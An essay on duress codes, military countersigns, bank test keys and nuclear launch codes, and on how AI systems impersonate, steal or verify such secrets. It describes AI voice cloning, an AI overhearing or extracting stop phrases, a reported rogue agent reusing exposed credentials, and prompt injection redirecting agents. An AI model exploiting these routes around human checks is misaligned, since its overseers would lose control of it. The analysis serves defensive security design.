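# Duress codes, countersigns and human-held secrets as checks on AI systems

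## The parts of a memorized check, and what changes when AI is involved

A memorized check is a procedure in which a person uses a secret they have memorized to prove who they are, authorize an order, or quietly signal that someone is forcing them. Examples include door codes, bank PINs, and the countersign, which is the agreed reply to a sentry's challenge. A duress code is a second code that a person can enter to appear to comply with a threat while alerting someone else that they need help. An AI system can imitate the person who holds a secret, try to discover the secret, or serve as the machine that has to recognize it.

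An office burglar alarm is a small example of the whole mechanism. An employee arrives to open up, and an attacker orders him to switch off the alarm. His normal code is 2-3-5-9. Using an arrangement from the U.S. Forest Service's *Electronic Physical Security Toolbox*, he types the digits backwards, 9-5-3-2. The alarm shuts down as the attacker wanted and the two walk in, but the monitoring station receives a covert "duress opening" signal.

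### Five parts

The check in the office has a secret, a holder who has memorized it, a channel that carries it, a verifier that checks it, and a response. Any one of these parts can fail while the others work.

Only the digits are secret here, not the reversing rule. *Panic Passwords*, Clark and Hengartner's analysis of such codes, makes the usual assumption in security engineering that the attacker knows how the system works and lacks only the code. An attacker who watched the employee type 2-3-5-9 last week will therefore recognize 9-5-3-2 as the duress code. Reversal also fails for a code such as 2-3-3-2, which reads the same in both directions and so has no duress form.

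The holder has to know the code and recall it while being threatened. *Change the detection system duress code using the touchscreen*, from the business alarm supplier Cox, advises owners to share the code with all trusted employees and make sure they know how it works. An employee who enters it by mistake brings police to an office where there is no emergency. The Louisville Metro Police Department's *Appropriate Use of Duress Hold up and Panic Alarms* warns that needless silent alarms endanger officers and the public and can lead to stiff fines for the user.

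The channel runs from the employee's fingers to the monitoring station and includes anything an onlooker can see or hear. For that reason, the U.S. Forest Service wants the keypad out of the public's sight and reach. If the line is cut, the panel may still shut down as normal while the message never leaves the building.

The verifier has to know the duress code when it arrives. Brinks Home's *What is a Duress Code?* tells the alarm company's customers that they must activate the code before they can use it. If nobody has, 9-5-3-2 is just a wrong code, and the attacker sees the panel reject it. The employee then has little time to enter a valid code, since a panel typically allows 20 to 30 seconds before it raises the alarm.

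Clark and Hengartner divide the last part, the response, into what the verifier does in secret and what it lets the people at the keypad see. In the office, the station secretly calls the police, while what people see has to look like an ordinary morning. According to *How do Duress Alarms Work?*, the alarm company SimpliSafe sounds no siren and makes no phone call after a customer enters the duress PIN. A siren would expose the employee at once, but silence won't help him unless someone comes.

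### Three jobs

People tend to confuse the functions of a keypad code because the same digits serve several. They prove identity when each employee has a separate code, as the Forest Service recommends, so that every log entry points to one person. They also authorize an act, because the panel shuts down for anyone whose code has that right. An employee can also signal duress by entering the digits in reverse.

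NIST's *Glossary*, part of the digital identity guidelines of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes authentication from authorization. Authentication is proving possession and control of a credential tied to an account, while authorization is deciding to grant access. A night cleaner can prove his identity and still have no right to open the safe. Chatbots can also separate the two. In *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer*, Abbas and Xu (2026) found that two models declared a user to be their developer on no real evidence, then said that the label brought no new access.

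Duress is separate from both identity and authority. The employee whom an attacker forces to switch off the alarm is who he claims to be and has the right to switch it off, so he correctly passes checks of both. NIST also asks some systems to establish "authentication intent" by requiring the holder to respond explicitly to each request, so that malicious software cannot use a credential without the holder's knowledge. The forced employee passes that test too, since he presses every key on purpose. Only an extra signal can show that he is acting unwillingly. But if the whole staff share one duress code, as Cox suggests, that signal alerts the monitoring station without identifying who is in trouble.

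Orders to an AI system divide the same way into stop orders, which halt or restrict the system, and release orders, which start it, widen its powers or lift a limit. Proof that the sender is the chief engineer does not show whether she may issue a release order on her own, or whether someone is threatening her while she types.

### Replay, shared secrets and signatures

A fixed code is open to replay, meaning anyone who sees or records it can use it again. NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* classifies passwords as not replay-resistant because the holder gives the same string every time.

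The usual remedy is challenge-response, in which the verifier asks a question that only someone with the secret can answer correctly. *Retailers, Do You Know Your Security Duress Code?* (Shooting Sports Retailer, 2018) describes a spoken version that some alarm companies have used. After a duress signal, a dispatcher phones the shop and asks for a password, and any word other than the agreed "all safe" one brings the police. Most monitoring agencies have dropped the call as cumbersome. The method also has a weakness in principle, because the question and its right answer never change, so an eavesdropper can reuse the answer.

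Replaying a recorded answer stops working once the challenge varies and the answer depends on it. Suppose the holder and verifier share the secret 3-8, and the rule is to add it to the challenge digit by digit, dropping any tens. If today's challenge is 5-1, the correct answer is 8-9. If tomorrow's is 2-6, the answer is 5-4, and a recording of 8-9 fails. But an eavesdropper who hears both 5-1 and 8-9 can subtract the challenge from the answer and recover 3-8. Computers prevent this with a hash function, a calculation that is easy to run forwards and infeasible to run backwards. The holder's device hashes the challenge together with the secret, and the verifier repeats the calculation and compares the results. As NIST notes, the challenge must never recur under the same secret, or an old answer would work again.

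An impostor can still pass the check by relaying messages live. The impostor poses as the verifier, passes the real verifier's question to the holder, and sends back the holder's answer. NIST considers any one-time code that a person types in by hand vulnerable to this kind of relay, because nothing ties the code to a particular session.

In all of these examples both sides know the secret, so it can leak from either side, and the verifier may hold the secrets of thousands of people. NIST tells verifiers to store passwords only in hashed form and to cut off a guesser after at most 100 failed attempts in a row. With 100 attempts, a guesser has a 1 in 100 chance of finding a random four-digit code. The limit doesn't stop a thief who has copied the stored record from testing all 10,000 codes on his own machine. Hashing slows each test, but there are too few codes for this to help much.

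With a digital signature, the verifier doesn't need a copy of the secret. The signer uses a private key to compute a mark on a message. Anyone with the matching public key can check the mark but can't use that key to forge one, so a thief who steals the verifier's files still can't sign messages. An intruder can still attempt a replay by recording a signed order to resume operation and sending it again. The repeated order will pass the check unless the signed text contains a fresh challenge that the verifier accepts only once.

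No one computes such signatures in their head, so a device stores the key and the holder memorizes the PIN that unlocks it. NIST calls this PIN an activation secret and requires that it never be sent to the remote verifier. The memorized part of the check is now only a few digits, and an attacker who forces the holder to enter them obtains a valid signature.

### Four places for an AI

Suppose an engineer in charge of an AI system and her deputy meet in person and agree on the phrase "copper lantern", which neither writes down. Whether the phrase protects anything depends on what role an AI plays in the check.

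The AI may be impersonating someone in the channel. If the deputy gets a call in the engineer's voice asking for an urgent change, he cannot rely on his ear to tell whether the engineer is speaking. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, cloned 220 speakers from two recorded prompts each and tested the results on 604 listeners. In one experiment, listeners judged a clone and the real speaker to be the same person about 80% of the time. In another, they recognized an AI voice as artificial only about 60% of the time. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026), 22 listeners sorted scam-call recordings into human and machine with 37.5% accuracy, below the 50% expected from guessing. That study is small and used generic commercial voices, so it is weak evidence of how well people know a colleague's voice.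 *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026) makes the general point that a voice can sound convincingly like someone without having come from that person. NIST's guidelines forbid voice matching as a login method.

The agreed phrase works well against voice cloning because the software works from samples of speech, and "copper lantern" is in none of them. In *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* (2025), an alert about text messages and AI-generated voice messages from people posing as officials, the FBI advises families to agree on a secret word or phrase. Some have done so unprompted. One participant in *Essential, Yet Overlooked* (2026), a study of identity checks for blind and low-vision people, described family code words that followed a run of fake emergency calls in AI voices. The deputy has to make the caller say the phrase, because saying it first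 himself would reveal it to an impostor.

An adversarial AI that sought the secret and had access to the company's calls and files could learn the phrase the first time the engineer spoke it on a line the AI could hear. The phrase would then offer no protection. In July 2026, Lacsina reported in *OpenAI says rogue AI agent accessed more services after Hugging Face incident* that an experimental agent had used exposed credentials to enter further online accounts. Exposed credentials are easier to steal than a phrase that exists only in two people's memories, so the case is better evidence about careless storage than about memorized secrets. With either kind of secret, a theft would do more harm if it were discovered late. The deputy, for example, would keep trusting a stolen phrase until the theft was discovered. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that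 OpenAI rated two of the new incidents critical, yet took months to discover or disclose them.

The AI can also be the verifier. When the engineer types "copper lantern" as a stop order, the system needs something to compare it with. A developer might put the phrase in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a language model receives before a conversation. Other users may then be able to extract the same phrase that defeated the voice clone. OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, guidance from a software security organization, warns developers against treating the system prompt as secret or keeping credentials in it, and recommends enforcing authorization outside the model.

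A model needs some such check to tell genuine orders from false ones. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), the company's statement of how its model Claude should behave, says Claude should suspect unverified claims that a message comes from Anthropic, and should comply with a request to pause if it genuinely comes from Anthropic. It also says Claude should be more cautious about instructions that unlock behavior than about instructions that restrict it. This difference matters if a phrase such as "copper lantern" leaks, because a thief could use it to interrupt the system's work if it is a stop order, or to widen the system's powers if it is a release order.

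Finally, the AI can be the subject of the check. To confirm that the system answering her is the one she installed, the engineer gives it the phrase to repeat on request. This check fails if someone copies the system. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, point out that people can copy a model's weights, the numbers that hold what it has learned, and run many instances at once. Anyone who also copies the instructions gets a second system that can repeat the phrase. A private key in protected hardware is harder to duplicate, and Otsuka and colleagues describe credentials that require a fresh signature for every request, so a stolen credential is useless without the key. Even then, the engineer learns only which process is answering, not what it will do next. The same model can give different outputs to the same input, and hostile text in a document can redirect an agent just after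 it has passed every check. She could instead keep a secret question and judge the system by its answer. That would test behavior, but only if the AI could not foresee the question or recognize it as a test.

One system can fill several of these roles at once. An assistant that reads the engineer's mail, transcribes her calls and must obey her stop order is both a listener on the channel and the verifier at the end of it. Clark and Hengartner assume that the verifier is trustworthy and does not collude with the attacker. They reconsider this assumption for internet voting, where a voter under pressure casts a false ballot with a duress code and has to trust the server to discard it. A receipt would let the voter confirm that the server had discarded the ballot, but the attacker could demand to see it too. Clark and Hengartner leave this problem unsolved.

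## Military passwords and countersigns

A watchword is a secret word that a commander gives to everyone on his side so that they can recognize one another in the dark. Each soldier is a holder of the word and becomes a verifier whenever he stops someone and demands it. Later armies often split the secret in two, so that the sentry speaks a challenge and the newcomer replies with the countersign. Both are forms of challenge-response with a fixed answer, and military writers have recorded their faults since the fourth century BC.

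### Choosing and issuing the word

Aeneas Tacticus, in *Poliorketika*, his manual on defending a besieged city, worried that soldiers would get the password wrong. Allies and mercenaries in the same army often used different words for the same thing. A soldier who heard "torch" at sunset might answer "light" at midnight, and his own side would take him for an enemy. Aeneas therefore recommended familiar words that suited the operation, such as Artemis the Huntress for a hunt, Hermes the Trickster for a stealthy action, and Heracles for a violent one.

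This advice makes a word easy to remember but also easy to guess. An enemy who suspects a stealthy raid might well try "Hermes". The *Seabee Combat Handbook, Volume 1*, a manual for the US Navy's construction troops, gives a modern example of the same mistake, in which the challenge "atomic" suggests the password "bomb". Language models are well suited to this kind of guessing because they learn by predicting the next word. Two unrelated words are safer but harder for a tired soldier to remember.

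The password also has to reach everyone intact. Onasander, in *The General (Strategikos)* (1928 translation), a Greek work of the first century AD, advises a general to pass it down through his officers, rank by rank. He warns that if the general announces it to the whole army himself, the soldiers will question each other about it and add or leave out parts.

The Roman army of the Republic distributed its watchword in writing. Every day at sunset, one man from the farthest company in each line of tents collected a wooden tablet bearing the night's watchword from a tribune, a senior officer. He took it back to his own lines and, in front of witnesses, handed it to the commander of the next company. The tablet passed from company to company and returned to the tribune before dark. If one failed to return, he used the marks on the tablets to identify which part of the camp it came from, and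 punished whoever had held it up. According to a translator's note to Livy's *Ab urbe condita* (1912 translation), the Romans did not usually give the word out by voice, and the tablet often carried the order of the day as well.

The tribune could tell from the returned tablets that every company had received the watchword, but not whether a spy had read it on the way. The watchword changed at the next sunset, which limited how long a spy could use it.

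### The exchange at a guard post

*Countersigns and Parole Words*, a chapter of the US Army's 1971 guard manual, describes the two-word version of the countersign, a challenge and a reply. A guard at an ammunition dump sees a group approaching and calls "Halt! Who is there?" while they are still far enough away for him to act if they rush him. Their leader answers that he is Sergeant Black of Delta Company. The guard has Black come forward alone, halts him again at close range and quietly gives the challenge, "Rainbow". Black quietly replies "Archer". If nothing else about him seems wrong, the guard lets him through and has him identify each of his men as they pass.

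The guard speaks first, which reveals half of the secret but lets Black know that he is talking to a guard from his own side. The manual tells Black to withhold the reply if he doesn't recognize the challenge. His reply, "Archer", shows the guard that he knows the countersign, but not that he is Black, because everyone on his side uses the same word. The manual therefore forbids guards to let anyone through on the password alone.

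The need for both sides to prove themselves is old. Aeneas Tacticus wanted patrols and outposts to question each other, since an enemy could pose as a patrol and ask all the questions. He reports that the Athenian general Iphicrates gave his patrols one word and his guards another. The first man questioned might answer "Zeus the Saviour" and the other "Poseidon", so an enemy who tricked one man into giving his word would still not know the other.

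When a challenge and its reply are a fixed pair, a spy who learns the challenge can use it to get the reply. For example, a spy who hears a guard say "Rainbow" and escapes can then challenge another soldier with "Rainbow" and hear the reply, "Archer".

Having Black identify his men protects against another trick, which Aeneas describes in his account of the capture of Ilium. The mercenary commander Charidemus won over a slave who regularly left the city at night to plunder. On the chosen night the slave returned on horseback, so that the guards would open the gate instead of the small door he normally used. The guards recognized him but didn't know that the captives with him were about thirty mercenaries in disguise, carrying hidden weapons. The mercenaries killed the gatekeeper and let in the rest of the force.

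Later that night a relief force arrived, and some of its soldiers slipped into Ilium among Charidemus's troops. Charidemus's men found them out because the newcomers' watchword was "Tyndaridae" and their own was "Dioscuri", two names for the twins Castor and Pollux. The story is evidence that a watchword can expose intruders even in a captured city at night. It supports Aeneas's own lesson, to avoid words with synonyms, less well because the two words belonged to opposing armies.

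The 1971 manual has a third secret, the parole word, which lets an officer test whether the guards know the countersign. The officer says "Sunshine" and the guard answers "Rainbow-Archer". "Sunshine" is therefore more useful to a thief than either of the other words, because any guard who hears it will recite both of them. Yet every guard has to know it to recognize an inspector. The army relied partly on deterrence. In wartime, a court-martial could impose the death penalty for disclosing the parole word or the countersign to someone not entitled to it. The U.S. Army's *Guard Duty* (2017), which replaced the 1971 manual, still has an appendix on countersigns and parole words.

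### The night battle at Epipolae

In 413 BC an Athenian army attacked Epipolae, the heights above the Sicilian city of Syracuse, at night. Thucydides describes the attack's failure in *History of the Peloponnesian War* (1919 translation). The Athenians were advancing in some disorder when a Boeotian force stood its ground and routed those in front. Others were still pushing forward, and many had only just finished the climb or were still climbing. In the moonlight, the men could see a figure but couldn't tell whose side he was on.

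The Athenians could tell friend from enemy only by the watchword, so they kept calling out for it. With everyone demanding it at once, they confused their own ranks, and the enemy soon learned the word. The Syracusans were winning and had stayed together, so they rarely needed to ask for theirs, and the Athenians had little chance to learn it. When a group of Athenians met a smaller enemy group, the enemy gave the Athenian word and got away. Athenians who met the enemy and could not answer were killed.

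A fixed word can leak each time someone uses it. If an enemy has a chance *p* of overhearing each use, and the uses are independent, the chance that the word is still secret after *n* uses is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a 2% chance per use, the word has about a 36% chance of staying secret through 50 uses and a 13% chance through 100. At Epipolae the soldiers were shouting the word, so the chance per use must have been far higher.

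Thucydides's account also shows that soldiers use a watchword more often when they are confused. The army that most needed its watchword spoke it most often, and the enemy learned it as a result. A fixed phrase for stopping an AI system could leak in the same way if a dozen operators repeated it over a shared line during an emergency.

The Athenians still trusted the password after the enemy learned it, so enemy soldiers could use it to pass safely. In one ancient story, the Theban commander Pammenes exploited this kind of trust deliberately. Facing a much larger army, he sent a spy into its camp to learn the password, then attacked at midnight. His men could answer every challenge, so the enemy could not tell them from its own soldiers, and he won completely.

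### Gestures and shorter lifetimes

An early remedy for eavesdropping was to add a silent sign to the spoken watchword. Onasander recommended a sign such as a wave of the hand or a dip of the spear, because the enemy heard the watchword often enough to learn it. Allies who spoke another language could also use the sign. He wanted armies to practice it in camp even when no battle was coming.

Aeneas gives similar signs for daylight. The man asking for the watchword might take off his cap or move his spear to his left hand, and the other man had to give the word and make the agreed movement. On dark nights, they replaced the gestures with a noise or a second word. The daytime gestures meant that an enemy had to watch as well as listen, but they were as fixed as the word, so anyone who saw and heard one full exchange could copy both.

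Changing the word daily limits how long a stolen one stays useful, but doesn't help when a word is leaked and exploited on the same night, as happened at Epipolae. Under the 1971 manual, headquarters could authorize lower units to choose a new countersign immediately if they needed one. That helps only if someone notices the leak, and the new word still has to reach every soldier who needs it, including those cut off from their unit.

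### A different answer each time

Radio made the problem worse, because an enemy with a receiver could hear every exchange on a frequency. Armies responded with printed authentication tables, which give a different answer for each challenge. The following table is a small example.

| Row | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | D | B | E | A | C |
| **B** | C | E | A | D | B |
| **C** | B | A | D | C | E |
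| **D** | E | C | B | A | D |
| **E** | A | D | C | E | B |

Two stations hold identical copies of the table. The first picks two letters at random and transmits "Bravo, Delta". The second finds the letter D in row B, at column 4. The letter directly below it is C, so the second station answers "Charlie". If the next challenge is "Alpha, Charlie", the second station finds C in column 5 of row A, looks one row down and answers "Bravo", so an enemy who replays "Charlie" fails.

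The US Army course *Operating Through Radio Jamming and Deception* gives an example from a full-sized table, in which the challenge "Charlie, X-ray" has the answer "India". The US military's DRYAD system worked on the same principle. Each sheet had 25 rows, each containing the letters A to Y in scrambled order. An impostor who guesses has a 1 in 25 chance of being right. Asking for two answers cuts that to 1 in 625 but uses up the sheet twice as fast.

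A DRYAD sheet becomes less secure with use because random challenges eventually repeat. It has about 600 possible challenges, so an eavesdropper who has recorded the answers to 30 of them can answer the next one by replay about 5% of the time. Units therefore replaced the sheet after a short period, such as six hours.

The rules for using the tables matter as much as the tables. The station that receives a call always makes the first challenge, because an enemy who could challenge first could call every station in turn and collect answers. A station also waits no more than 15 seconds for a reply before it issues a new challenge. This leaves an enemy little time to pass the challenge to a genuine station and send back its answer, though a fast enemy could still do so.

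Some messages, such as an order imposing radio silence, have to go out when nobody can reply. The sender takes the next unused pair of letters from a printed list and ends the message with, for example, "Authentication is Hotel Foxtrot". Every station crosses that pair off and treats any second use as an attempted intrusion. But nothing ties the letters to the wording of the order. If an enemy jams the original message for some stations, those stations won't have crossed the pair off, and he can attach the pair to his own order. A digital signature prevents this because it covers the text.

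Tables solve most of the replay problem, but the soldier has to carry the secret on a sheet, because he can't memorize 625 scrambled letters the way he could a single word like "Archer". Anyone who photographs the sheet has every answer until the table expires.

### Questions that any compatriot could answer

Soldiers who meet without a current password could fall back on shared culture. A guard might ask a stranger something that people from home know, such as the capital of a state or the winner of a sports championship, though such knowledge may not really be secret. The guard needs no password sheet or prior agreement with the stranger, and can ask a different question each time.

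Such a test works only if the enemy lacks the knowledge. At Epipolae, soldiers on both sides sang a battle hymn, the paean, and Thucydides considered this the most damaging source of confusion. Some of the Athenians' allies were Dorian Greeks, whose paean sounded much like the enemy's. Whenever these allies sang, they terrified the rest of the Athenian army, and soldiers on the same side ended up fighting each other.

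The test also fails if people on the guard's own side lack the knowledge, because the guard can't tell an officer who doesn't follow sport from a spy by their answers. Suppose 1,000 genuine soldiers and five impostors pass through a checkpoint, and 95% of the genuine soldiers answer correctly. The guards will detain 50 of their own people to catch at most five impostors.

Questions about state capitals, match results, song lyrics and regional slang work much less well against a language model, because these subjects all appear in the kind of public text it is trained on. The model will usually answer better than the average soldier, so guards will go on detaining forgetful people while letting the model through. Harder questions don't help, because people run out of obscure facts long before the model does. A guard might become suspicious of a stranger who knows too much, but the model's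 operator can instruct it to get a few answers wrong.

### Code words and private questions on the telephone

Checks against AI voice cloning therefore need information that has never been public. The FBI advises families to agree on a secret word or phrase, which works like a watchword for telephone calls. An eavesdropper has far fewer chances to hear it than to hear the Athenian watchword, because a family may need its word only once in several years.

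The deputy who shares "copper lantern" with the engineer follows the radio rule and makes any caller say it first. This stops an impostor from calling and asking him for the phrase, as Aeneas feared a false patrol would do. But if an impostor diverts the engineer's call and answers in the deputy's place, she will give him the phrase. If the deputy had a separate reply, as Iphicrates might have arranged, a wrong answer would alert her to the fraud, but she would already have revealed her own phrase, because one side must speak first when the phrases are fixed.

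Families can limit the damage by agreeing on several phrases and using each only once, like the crossed-off pairs on the radio list. But each extra phrase is another thing to remember, and people easily forget phrases they hardly ever use. Only one participant in *Essential, Yet Overlooked* described family code words, so we can't tell from that paper how many relatives could recall theirs during a frightening call.

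A private question needs less preparation. The deputy could ask what the two of them argued about on the train home from a conference. Unlike a state capital, the answer can't be looked up in an almanac. He can also choose a new question each time, so a recording of an earlier call won't help an impostor.

The answer may still be in an email, a photograph or a calendar, where an AI system with access to the engineer's files could find it. Some answers are also easy to predict. If the deputy asks what they ate while working late, "pizza" is a good guess. A useful question has an answer that is hard to guess, that neither of them has written down, and that both remember the same way. If the real engineer has forgotten the argument on the train, the deputy will hang up on her, but he can correct the mistake by calling her back on a number he already knows.

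## Codes that authorize bank transfers, nuclear launches and emergency broadcasts

A guard who hears the right password can still look at the man who gave it, but a bank clerk who receives a payment order by telegraph has only the message. The clerk has to rely on the code to tell whether the order is genuine, so anyone who has the code can move the money from a distance. Missile crews and broadcasters also act on coded orders from people they can't see.

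### Bank test keys

To save money on telegrams, banks used codebooks in which one word stood for a whole phrase. Slides by the computer scientist Steven Bellovin show the Federal Reserve's 1921 edition, in which "hypocrisy" meant the President and "ignorant" a US Senator. Codebooks didn't prove who had sent a message, so banks added a test key, a number that the sending bank computed from the payment details and a secret table. The receiving bank checked the number by repeating the calculation with its own copy of the table.

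Suppose a bank in Los Angeles wants a bank in London to pay out $52,000 on the 14th of the month. The two banks share a table that includes these entries.

| Detail of the order | Secret number |
|---|---|
| 14th of the month | 27 |
| US dollars | 13 |
| 50,000 | 61 |
| 90,000 | 19 |
| 2,000 | 38 |

The Los Angeles bank adds 27, 13, 61 and 38 and ends its telegram with "test 139". The London bank looks up the same entries, also gets 139, and pays. If a dishonest telegraph clerk changes the amount to $92,000, the London bank gets 97 instead of 139 and rejects the order.

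However, simple addition reveals the differences between table entries. A clerk who sees genuine orders for $52,000 and $92,000 on the same day, with test numbers 139 and 97, learns that changing the 5 to a 9 lowers the total by 42. On any later day he can change a $52,000 order to $92,000 by subtracting 42 from its test number, without knowing any entry in the table. He can also resend an order on the day it was issued, unless the calculation includes a serial number.

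The American codebreaker William Friedman designed a machine to do a more complicated calculation. His patent papers, released by the US National Security Agency (NSA), describe an operator setting two rotors to the message's serial number, one to the currency and six to the amount. The day's key is the order of the rotors on their shaft. Friedman suggested extra rotors for the first letters of the payee's name. Without them, a thief could change the payee while keeping the amount the same. Another NSA record describes a US bank using such a device for a deposit in London. Test keys were later built into software, and an IBM banking-system manual includes a test-key function for telex messages.

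Both banks hold the table, so London could compute a valid number for an order that Los Angeles never sent. Unlike a digital signature, the number therefore couldn't prove which bank wrote a disputed order.

### Stanley Rifkin and the code on the wall

In 1978 Security Pacific National Bank in Los Angeles authorized wire transfers with a code that changed every day. Stanley Rifkin worked for a contractor developing a backup system for the bank's wire room. According to the encyclopedia entry *Stanley Mark Rifkin*, he noticed that staff there often wrote down the day's code. On October 25 he talked his way into the room, read the code off the wall and memorized it, then left and used it to order a transfer by telephone. *Rifkin, a Documentary History* (Becker, 1980) puts the theft at $10.2 million.

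Rifkin planned to put the money into diamonds. Time's *The Ultimate Heist* traces the purchase to Russalmaz, a Soviet diamond seller with an office in Geneva. On October 14 Russalmaz received a message from a "Mr. Nelson" of Security Pacific, who vouched for the buyer's finances. A few days later Mr. Nelson called to say when the buyer's representative would arrive.

The people who held the bank's code left it where any visitor to the room could read it. The code was still valid, the telephone carried it correctly, and the clerk who received it followed the rules in accepting it. Changing the code daily may have encouraged the leak, since few people memorize a number that expires overnight. Rifkin used the code on the day he read it, so the daily change came too late, as it did at Epipolae.

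The wire room's staff also let Rifkin in, though he had no authority to be there that day. Bank officials explained in *Bank may make $5M profit on theft* (The Press, 1978) that employees knew him and assumed he was there on the same business as some months before. The guards at Ilium had made the same mistake with the slave they recognized.

Even after Rifkin had the code, the clerk could have stopped him by calling back on a number from the bank's own directory or by asking a second employee to approve the payment. A test key would have been harder to steal at a glance, because he would have needed the table as well as the day's number.

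### From the president to the launch crew

A US president can order a nuclear strike without anyone else's approval but needs other people to carry it out. According to Burr (2025), John F. Kennedy asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff in early 1962 how he could launch a strike at once, without preparation by Pentagon staff. In a memo quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *The Real Story of the "Football" That Follows the President Everywhere*, he also asked, "How would the person who received my instructions verify them?"

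*All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) describes how the US president currently orders a nuclear launch. The president has a plastic card, nicknamed the biscuit, which carries a random code. The code proves his identity to officers at a command center, usually the one in the Pentagon, but does not unlock any weapons. The officers turn his order into an encrypted message of about 150 characters, which contains the strike plan, the launch time, authentication codes for the crews and codes to unlock the missiles. They can send it within a minute.

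A submarine crew that receives a launch order needs its own proof that the order is genuine. Arms Control Wonk's *Biscuits, Cookies, and Nuclear Bombs* (2010) explains how the crew gets it. A machine at the National Security Agency stamps the same random code on two plastic cards and seals each in foil before anyone can read it. One card goes to the submarine and the other to Strategic Command, the headquarters responsible for US nuclear forces. To send a launch order, officers at headquarters break open their card and copy the code into the message. The submarine's captain then opens the other card and compares the two codes.

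The code on the captain's card differs from the president's, so a captain who opens his card early can't use it to impersonate the president. The crew can also tell from the foil whether someone has opened the card, a protection that the code in Rifkin's wire room lacked. People make the comparison by eye, which Arms Control Wonk considers sensible because an intruder could hack a computer that did it.

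A two-person rule guards against one person acting alone. Under the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of official guidance, at least two authorized people must be present whenever anyone has access to a nuclear weapon. Each must understand the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. In Titan II missile control centers, the two launch switches were too far apart for one person to turn both keys (Wellerstein, 2018, *Two-man rule*). The rule divides an action between people, unlike a threshold scheme, which divides the secret.

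Launching land-based missiles takes more than one crew. Knight-Boyle reports that five crews of two officers control each squadron of 50 missiles, and that any two crews can launch them by turning their keys. If each crew has a 20% chance of being unable to act, at least two will still be able to launch about 99.3% of the time. If each crew instead has a 1 in 1,000 chance of turning its keys without an order, the chance that two or more will do so is about 1 in 100,000, even before counting the protection from any locks.

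Those figures depend on the crews failing independently, but all the crews act on the same message. If headquarters sends a mistaken order with valid codes, every crew will find that the codes match. The U.S. Air Force's *The myth of the big red button* states that the missile system has no single point of failure. That may be true of the equipment, but the president alone still decides whether to launch.

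Locks don't depend on anyone's judgment. A permissive action link is a device that prevents a weapon from arming or launching until someone enters the right code. In *The secret code is 00000000* (2004), Bellovin distinguishes these links, which are inside the weapon's tamper-resistant barrier, from launch controls on the missile that carries it. The United States wanted the links mainly for weapons stationed with its allies, especially in West Germany, where Soviet forces might have captured them. The launch controls also work against a disloyal crew, if the crew doesn't already have the code.

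### The missing cards

The president's code is random letters and numbers, so presidents carry it on a card and sometimes lose the card. Burr says Jimmy Carter left his in clothes that went to the dry cleaner, though Knight-Boyle treats the story as a rumor. When a gunman shot Ronald Reagan in 1981, hospital staff removed his clothes, separating him from the card. Burr says it turned up in a shoe, Smithsonian Magazine says a plastic hospital bag, and Knight-Boyle says a hospital trash can. The aide who carried Reagan's war plans and communications equipment had been left behind at the hotel where the shooting happened.

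The card with Bill Clinton's nuclear codes went missing for months around 2000, according to General Hugh Shelton, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whose account appears in *Did President Clinton or One of His Aides Lose the Nuclear Codes?* A Defense Department official was supposed to check the codes every 30 days and replace them every four months. When the official came to check them, an aide said that Clinton had the codes on him but was in a meeting. The official agreed to check them the next month, when a colleague came instead and heard the same excuse. The aide admitted that the codes were gone only when it was time to replace them.

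Robert Patterson, a former military aide, wrote that Clinton lost the codes in 1998, and CBS News could not tell whether he and Shelton were describing the same incident. Arms Control Wonk questions parts of both accounts. Patterson wrote that he was in the Oval Office at seven on a morning when Clinton's released schedule showed no meeting before nine. Shelton wrote that a launch would have been impossible without the president's card, but other people hold the codes that unlock the weapons. A missing card would mainly have made it hard to convince officers that an order was lawful.

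The Defense Department replaced the codes within minutes of learning they were lost. The loss had gone undetected for much longer because the checkers accepted an aide's assurance instead of interrupting the president to look at the card. Shelton says checkers must now wait until they see it. An inspector who checks an emergency code for an AI system would have to do the same, since a holder who has lost or forgotten the code may be reluctant to admit it.

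### The dispute over eight zeros

Bruce Blair, a former launch officer who later campaigned to abolish nuclear weapons, alleged in 2004 that the unlock code for Minuteman missiles had once been 00000000. He argued that the Air Force feared a delayed launch more than an unauthorized one. Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014) reports that the House Armed Services Committee asked the Pentagon about the claim, and the military replied that nobody had ever used a code of eight zeros to enable a Minuteman. According to Commonplace Facts (2020), the military also said that two control centers had to command a launch, using codes that neither stored.

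Blair (2015) responded with the Air Force's own documents. A 1973 technical manual shows a panel with eight code wheels and says that crews should normally leave them at zero. The launch checklist tells a crew member to turn a switch beside the wheels but has no step for entering a code. Blair writes that Strategic Air Command, which then ran the missile force, replaced the panels in 1977. The 1978 checklist adds a step for entering an unlock code. In his view, the military had described the later system to Congress as if it had existed all along.

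Maggelet (2019) objects in *US Nuclear Weapons Not On "Hair Trigger" Alert* that the Minuteman panel had only six code wheels. The 1973 manual shows eight, so he may be thinking of the later version. Blair gives that version's normal setting as "P7" repeated six times, which would fit six wheels.

The normal setting in the 1973 manual doesn't prove Blair's claim, since crews could have left the wheels at zero in peacetime and changed them for a launch. The checklist is better evidence because it includes no such change. The command's official history of 1977, which Blair quotes, is stronger still. The command's stated aim was to remove the enabling code from the control center and have the crew receive it in the launch order, so crews already had what they needed to unlock the missiles. The military's denial could be literally true if the military didn't count a row of zeros as a code, but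 then the missiles had no secret code.

Bellovin criticizes Blair for confusing weapon locks with launch controls, but the all-zero code doesn't surprise him, because the Pentagon worried that a malfunction might prevent a launch. Under nuclear planners' "always/never" rule, a weapon must always work when the president orders its use and never at any other time. Strategic Air Command gave more weight to "always". An eight-digit code has 100 million possible values, but it offers no security against a crew that knows it.

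The command changed its mind to save money. It wanted fewer crews, each on duty more often, so it decided to let one officer sleep during a shift. An unlock code from outside would compensate for having only one officer awake. Blair says that officers had already been sleeping on duty, in violation of the two-person rule, and that the Air Force had ignored it.

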